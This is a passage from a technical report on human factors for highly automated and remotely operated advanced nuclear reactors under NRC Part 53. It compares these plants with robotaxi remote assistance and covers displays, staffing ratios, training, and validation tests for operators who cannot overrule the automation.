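In 2021 O'Hara, Fleger and their co-authors examined eight small advanced reactors and identified five human factors issues that needed further work: identifying important human actions, autonomous operation, staffing, interfaces and remote operation. The NRC's March 2026 guidance shows that several gaps remained. Its reviewers have no separate guidance for fully automated systems, although parts of the existing automation guidance apply. Guidance on adaptive automation doesn't cover what should trigger a change in who does the work. Reviewers also have no guidance for judging a proposal to let unlicensed people do work that the rules reserve for licensed operators.

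For remote operation, the NRC told reviewers to look to industries such as deep-sea drilling and satellite control, and to use considerable engineering judgement in deciding what applied to nuclear plants. It also acknowledged that its guidance needed updating to cover what operators do to monitor passive systems, back them up and turn them off.

The agency has begun to fill these gaps. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) page lists a letter from April with recommendations for guidance on remote operation. Work on autonomous operation appears to be at an earlier stage, since the title of RIL 2026-02, published on 1 May, describes an assessment of what technical basis the agency still needs. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, surveys the automation that designers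 may use but does not assess whether existing guidance is adequate, which later reports may do.

Part 53 already requires applicants to explain how they assigned safety functions to passive features and inherent characteristics, but the NRC's main guidance for reviewing those choices rests on research from the early 1980s. A research information letter on function allocation, RIL 2026-05, still had no publication date in late August 2026.

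## Designing and testing the jobs that remain

Nobody at the duct reactor has to act in an accident, but somebody still has to notice if a technician leaves a cover on the ducts or an engineer issues a wrong temperature limit. HFES's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) adds that even a fully automated plant will depend on people to diagnose problems and manage a safe shutdown after events its designers may not have foreseen. Robotaxis need people in similar roles, and they also carry passengers and encounter fire crews who may have no training on them.

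A designer could start by dividing knowledge and authority like this:

| Person | Must know | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | Whether each machine's protection is intact, and who can repair it | Stop the machine, send people to it and declare an emergency |
| Remote assistant | What the car will do with each possible answer | Answer or decline to, but not cancel collision avoidance |
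| Maintainer | Which protection the work disables, and how to prove that it works again | Take equipment out of service under stated conditions |
| Emergency responder | How to tell that the machine can't move or restart | Immobilise it and get people out |
| Passenger | How to end the ride and reach a person | Ask the car to stop, and call for help |
| Person who configures or updates the automation | Which settings the safety analysis relies on | Prepare a change for somebody else to test and approve |

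eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) requires every Part 53 plant to train its supervisors, technicians and other operating staff, including those who give engineering advice. It doesn't mention the people who configure software, although one of their changes can reach a whole fleet. The list is only a minimum, and an owner would be wise to add them.

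Companies can't count on being able to train emergency responders or passengers. California requires companies with driverless cars to give the emergency services a plan that explains how to reach a remote operator and how to make sure the car is no longer driving itself. Passengers may not read any instructions, so their stop button should make the car look for a safe place to stop instead of braking at once, which could leave them stopped in a tunnel.

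### Displays for an operator who cannot overrule

An operator with an override needs a display that helps them decide, in time, whether to use it. Without an override, the operator needs to know what the automation is doing, whether its protection is intact, which commands it will refuse and when to call for help. Section 53.730(b) in the eCFR already covers part of this. Its first seven paragraphs would apply to the duct reactor as follows:

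| Paragraph | What the plant must provide | Example at the duct reactor |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | A minimum set of safety readings, with their full range, trends and warnings near limits | Fuel temperature over the past day |
| (b)(2) | Automatic indication of which safety systems are operable and which are bypassed | A notice that the airflow interlock is off for a test |
| (b)(3) | Direct indication of whether equipment can perform its safety function | Measured airflow, not a record that somebody removed the covers |
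| (b)(4) | Instruments that measure, record and display key conditions, including possible fuel damage | Temperatures of the fuel, the vessel and the outgoing air |
| (b)(5) | Detection and control of leaks in systems that pass through safety barriers | An alarm for a leaking pipe where it leaves the containment |
| (b)(6) | Monitoring of radiation in the plant, in normal operation and accidents | Readings that a fire crew needs before going in |
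| (b)(7) | At self-reliant plants, data for assessing emergencies and the means to send staff and carry out the emergency plan | A working line to the nearest technician |

For an operator who can't overrule the automation, (b)(2) and (b)(3) matter most. That operator's job is largely to notice when protection has been lost. A display can hide the loss if it bases the protection's status on a command or a work order, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

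None of the seven paragraphs requires a display to show which commands the automation will refuse or what it will do next. An operator who asks for more power and gets no response may conclude that the control is broken and look for a way round it. The display should therefore mark a command as unavailable before the operator tries it, and give the reason. It should also show how long a fault can wait, who can repair it and how long they would take to arrive, so that the decision to call for help depends less on how much the operator tends to worry.

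### Showing what the automation intends

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses three levels of transparency, based on Endsley's account of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the machine's current state, level 2 shows the reasons for its behaviour, and level 3 shows what it will do. During a blockage, a display at the duct reactor might show that power is at 60%, that low airflow is the reason, and that power will drop to 40% in ten minutes unless the airflow recovers.

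The experimental evidence for such displays is encouraging but thin. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work and found 17. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported benefits from showing what the automation of individual plant components was doing. But their third experiment, with automation that carried out procedures, did not reproduce them. Perhaps a display can show everything relevant about an automatic valve, but not about a program working through a long series of decisions. A self-reliant plant could have both kinds of automation, so evidence for displays of component automation wouldn't justify displays of procedure automation.

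In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, novices managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent, but information about its confidence didn't help. The paper notes that studies of experts in more realistic tasks have generally also found better performance with transparency, but it advises caution where decisions are urgent. Participants could reject bad advice, which an operator without an override can't do. Understanding the automation better would help that operator mainly if it led to better calls for help, and designers would have to test that separately.

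A vibration could be a good way to draw a supervisor's attention to one screen among many. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored hazards around ground and aerial vehicles using visual information, touch signals or both. Touch signals alone improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. Both measures were the participants' own ratings, so the result doesn't show that they would have noticed more hazards.

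Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, add that owners and regulators must be able to trace the automation's behaviour after a failure. A log of the commands the automation refused, with the reason for each, would help both them and the operator on the next shift.

### Supervising from another place

Two NRC psychologists, writing for ANS, say the agency's April 2026 letter on remote operation, RIL 2026-01, examines centralised control and splitting duties between people on and off the site. While the agency was preparing to review such designs, *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, described three hypothetical concepts and compared them with an ordinary on-site control room (Concept A).

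| Concept | Who controls the reactor | Main difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| B | Operators on site, while a remote centre watches | Keeping advice from turning into control |
| C | A remote centre, with a full control room and staff on site who can take over | Handing over without confusion |
| D | A remote centre, with few controls and perhaps nobody on site | Understanding a place that nobody can look at directly |

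In Concept B, the remote centre may only observe. But if its staff recommend opening a valve, or a supervisor there tells the local crew to raise power, it becomes unclear who is operating the reactor. The owner should decide in advance whether the local crew may refuse.

Concept C needs a reliable way to establish who has control at each moment. Hughes Green and colleagues warn that small differences between the two sites' displays, such as in colours or terms, could give the person taking over a false picture of the plant. Research on autonomous ships offers some support for focusing on handovers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that unsafe human control actions on these ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An owner could require the person giving up control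 to read out the plant's state, and the person taking over to read it back from their own display.

Concept D relies on sensors, video and communication links to replace what someone on site would see, hear or smell. An operator who runs several sites may act on the wrong reactor. If the safety analysis includes a required action by the remote operator, losing the link is a safety problem. When the paper appeared, NRC staff were still considering whether safety analyses should include such actions. A self-reliant plant would stay safe without the link, but its operator could no longer monitor it.

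Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations*, suggest that a remote centre might need at least three communication channels, for control, safety and monitoring. They also describe a highly automated reactor whose remote supervisor receives data but can't send anything back. A one-way link would protect the plant from mistaken or malicious commands, but it would not by itself allow the immediate shutdown that Part 53 requires. A designer could keep most of that protection by adding a separate inbound channel that carries only the shutdown signal.

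All this remains largely untested in nuclear power. *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken, 2026) reports that GE Vernova Hitachi has proposed demonstrating remote operation on MARVEL, a small reactor under construction at Idaho National Laboratory.

### How many machines for each person

Part 53 sets no maximum number of reactors per operator, so the owner proposes a number and the NRC decides whether to approve it. *Addressing Work Design in Future Operations of Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh, 2026) examines one design in which three operators run up to 12 units, or four each. Stevens and colleagues envisage one team managing many microreactors and think the labour savings could decide whether these reactors can compete. Those savings would come from having fewer staff, remote personnel and central management of several facilities,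 all of which *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) lists as human factors challenges.

Robotaxi companies use higher ratios for a narrower job. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said the cars received assistance 2% to 4% of the time. An assistant would therefore be busy 30% of the time with 15 cars at 2%, and 80% of the time with 20 cars at 4%. In the queueing model used earlier for a fleet, the average wait at 80% would be four times the average time needed to answer a request.

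Sharing the work reduces that wait. If five equally busy assistants share 100 cars, and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls from four times the length of a request to about 0.55 times, or from four minutes to 33 seconds for one-minute requests. Reactor operators can't share work so easily, because someone who has watched one unit for weeks is more likely to spot an odd reading there than a colleague who happens to be free. So a reactor owner should be cautious about copying a car fleet's staffing ratio.

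### Training and rare skills

Section 53.805 in the eCFR also requires the owner of a self-reliant plant to make sure that generally licensed operators can keep to the plant's technical limits, judge whether equipment is fit for service, control maintenance and changes to the plant's configuration, comply with limits on radioactive releases, and notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities.

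Only one of these duties, the shutdown, is a direct command to the reactor. The rest resemble a duty manager's work, so an owner who trained these operators mainly to handle controls would neglect most of their job.

eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) requires the owner to derive the training from an analysis of the job. Operators must practise on the plant's controls or a simulator and pass an initial examination, which an NRC representative may attend. They must later pass further examinations, at intervals that the owner proposes and the NRC approves. Anyone who fails one of these stops doing the job until they have had any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The owner must also keep operators familiar with the plant's condition and have a plan for restoring proficiency that lapses.

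The rule leaves the frequency of practice open, which makes sense because skills fade at different rates. Suppose that all operators can perform a rare task after practising it, but that 30% can no longer do it a year later, with the loss following a constant rate. These numbers are invented. If *r* is the yearly rate of loss and *t* the years between practice sessions, then

average share who can do the task = (1 − e^(−*rt*))/(*rt*)

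Here *r* is about 0.36. With yearly practice, an average of 84% of operators would be able to do the task when needed, and with practice every three months, about 96%. A checklist might achieve as much with less effort if the operator has time to read it, which is usually the case at a self-reliant plant. The owner could then reserve the practice sessions for skills that nobody can look up, such as recognising that a reading makes no sense.

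Unannounced drills can help with that. Airport security services add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners something to find and shows how often they find it. A reactor owner could simulate faults in a similar way, preferably on a separate training display so that a drill never hides a real reading.

Vendors may end up doing much of the training. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists centralised and vendor-provided programmes among the new issues the agency expects to address. A vendor can pass on lessons from every plant it has sold, but may know little about a particular site's roads, weather or fire service. At least the training on calling for help should therefore take place locally.

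### Validation when no action is required

If crews have no required actions to complete within a time limit, testers need other validation criteria. They can first run the simulated accident with nobody at the controls, then repeat it with an operator. The operator has done no harm if the plant ends up at least as safe as it did unattended. Testers should also check whether the operator recognises lost protection soon enough and gives the right information to the right person. All of these checks are necessary because an operator who does nothing will pass the first, and one who keeps reporting faults indiscriminately will eventually report a real one.

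The time limit for recognition can come from the safety analysis. Suppose the duct reactor has two sets of ducts, either of which can cool the fuel, and one set becomes blocked every two years on average. If the analysis allows the reactor to spend 0.1% of its time with only one clear set, each blockage can last an average of 17.5 hours. If travelling to the site and clearing the ducts take 13.5 hours, the operator has four hours to notice the problem and call a technician.

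In this illustrative scenario, one operator supervises six duct reactors from a remote centre during an ordinary eight-hour shift. After an hour, debris blocks the north ducts at unit 4. The airflow sensor there sticks at its last normal reading, but the outgoing air slowly gets hotter. An hour later, the grid controller phones to ask for more power from unit 4, and the automation prevents the increase because of the high temperature. The operator could lift this restriction by marking the temperature sensor as faulty. The south ducts would still keep the fuel cool, but the operator would have removed the only sign of the blockage.

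| What the testers check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intervention | Leaves the protection and its sensors in service | Marks the temperature sensor as faulty, or shuts down the wrong unit |
| Recognition | Within four hours of the blockage, identifies the north ducts at unit 4 as possibly blocked | Trusts the normal airflow reading, or suspects another unit |
| Escalation | Within the same four hours, sends a technician to the right ducts and tells the engineer on call that the readings disagree | Leaves out the location or the disagreement, or waits for the next shift |
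| A similar shift with no fault | Sends nobody out and shuts nothing down | Calls out a technician without good reason |

If the operator shuts down unit 4, the testers should record it and ask why. They should not score it as a pass or a fail, because the shutdown is a reasonable precaution but may leave a town short of heat.

A design fails the test for a self-reliant plant if an operator's credible mistake disables protection that the plant needs. Testers should therefore try to provoke such mistakes with misleading readings and plausible requests, and should test technicians and software engineers as well as operators. They might interrupt a technician who is halfway through removing the duct covers. Robotaxi companies could show a remote assistant an unclear image for which the right answer is "I can't tell", or ask firefighters who have never seen the car to immobilise it.

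To show with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten operators would pass, testers would need 29 operators in a row to pass. A single plant may not have 29 operators, but owners of the same design could pool their results, and unannounced drills could add more results after the plant opens.

### Whether competent people will want the work

One objection to these jobs is that capable people won't stay in a job watching a machine they can't overrule. Those who remain might then be too bored or inexperienced to notice the rare problem that justifies employing them.

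Reegård and colleagues partly support this worry. They use a model in which a job's demands, such as a heavy workload or unclear duties, cause strain, while resources such as autonomy and support from colleagues relieve it and keep people engaged. When they compared the 12-unit design with a conventional plant, they found potential for greater mental demands, conflicting roles, and both too much and too little work. Operators would have better information and tools but less varied work and less support from colleagues. The analysis relied on documents and two nuclear process experts, so it identifies risks but doesn't show that operators would suffer from them. The team acknowledges that simulator experiments can't reveal how a job affects people over months or years.

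The objection gives too much weight to the override, though. Reegård and colleagues point out that control room operators already have fairly little autonomy, because schedules and procedures prescribe much of what they do. A generally licensed operator would decide whether equipment is fit for service, direct maintenance staff and have the ability to stop the reactor, which is more authority than many skilled jobs offer. The objection is stronger for a remote assistant who answers one question after another about camera images, because that job has much less authority.

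Owners can improve the job without giving anyone an override. Operators could spend one week in four inspecting equipment on site, or take turns investigating faults across the fleet. Either would vary the work and help them understand what they see on the screen. Two operators could share a room even if the workload needs only one, although this would use up some of the savings that make remote operation attractive.

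Nobody yet has data on how long people stay in these reactor jobs. Owners could record resignations, unfilled posts and drill results, and ask people who leave whether the lack of authority was a reason. They have a financial motive to do so, because the eCFR requires a plant to maintain the staffing in its approved plan until it has closed permanently and removed its fuel.
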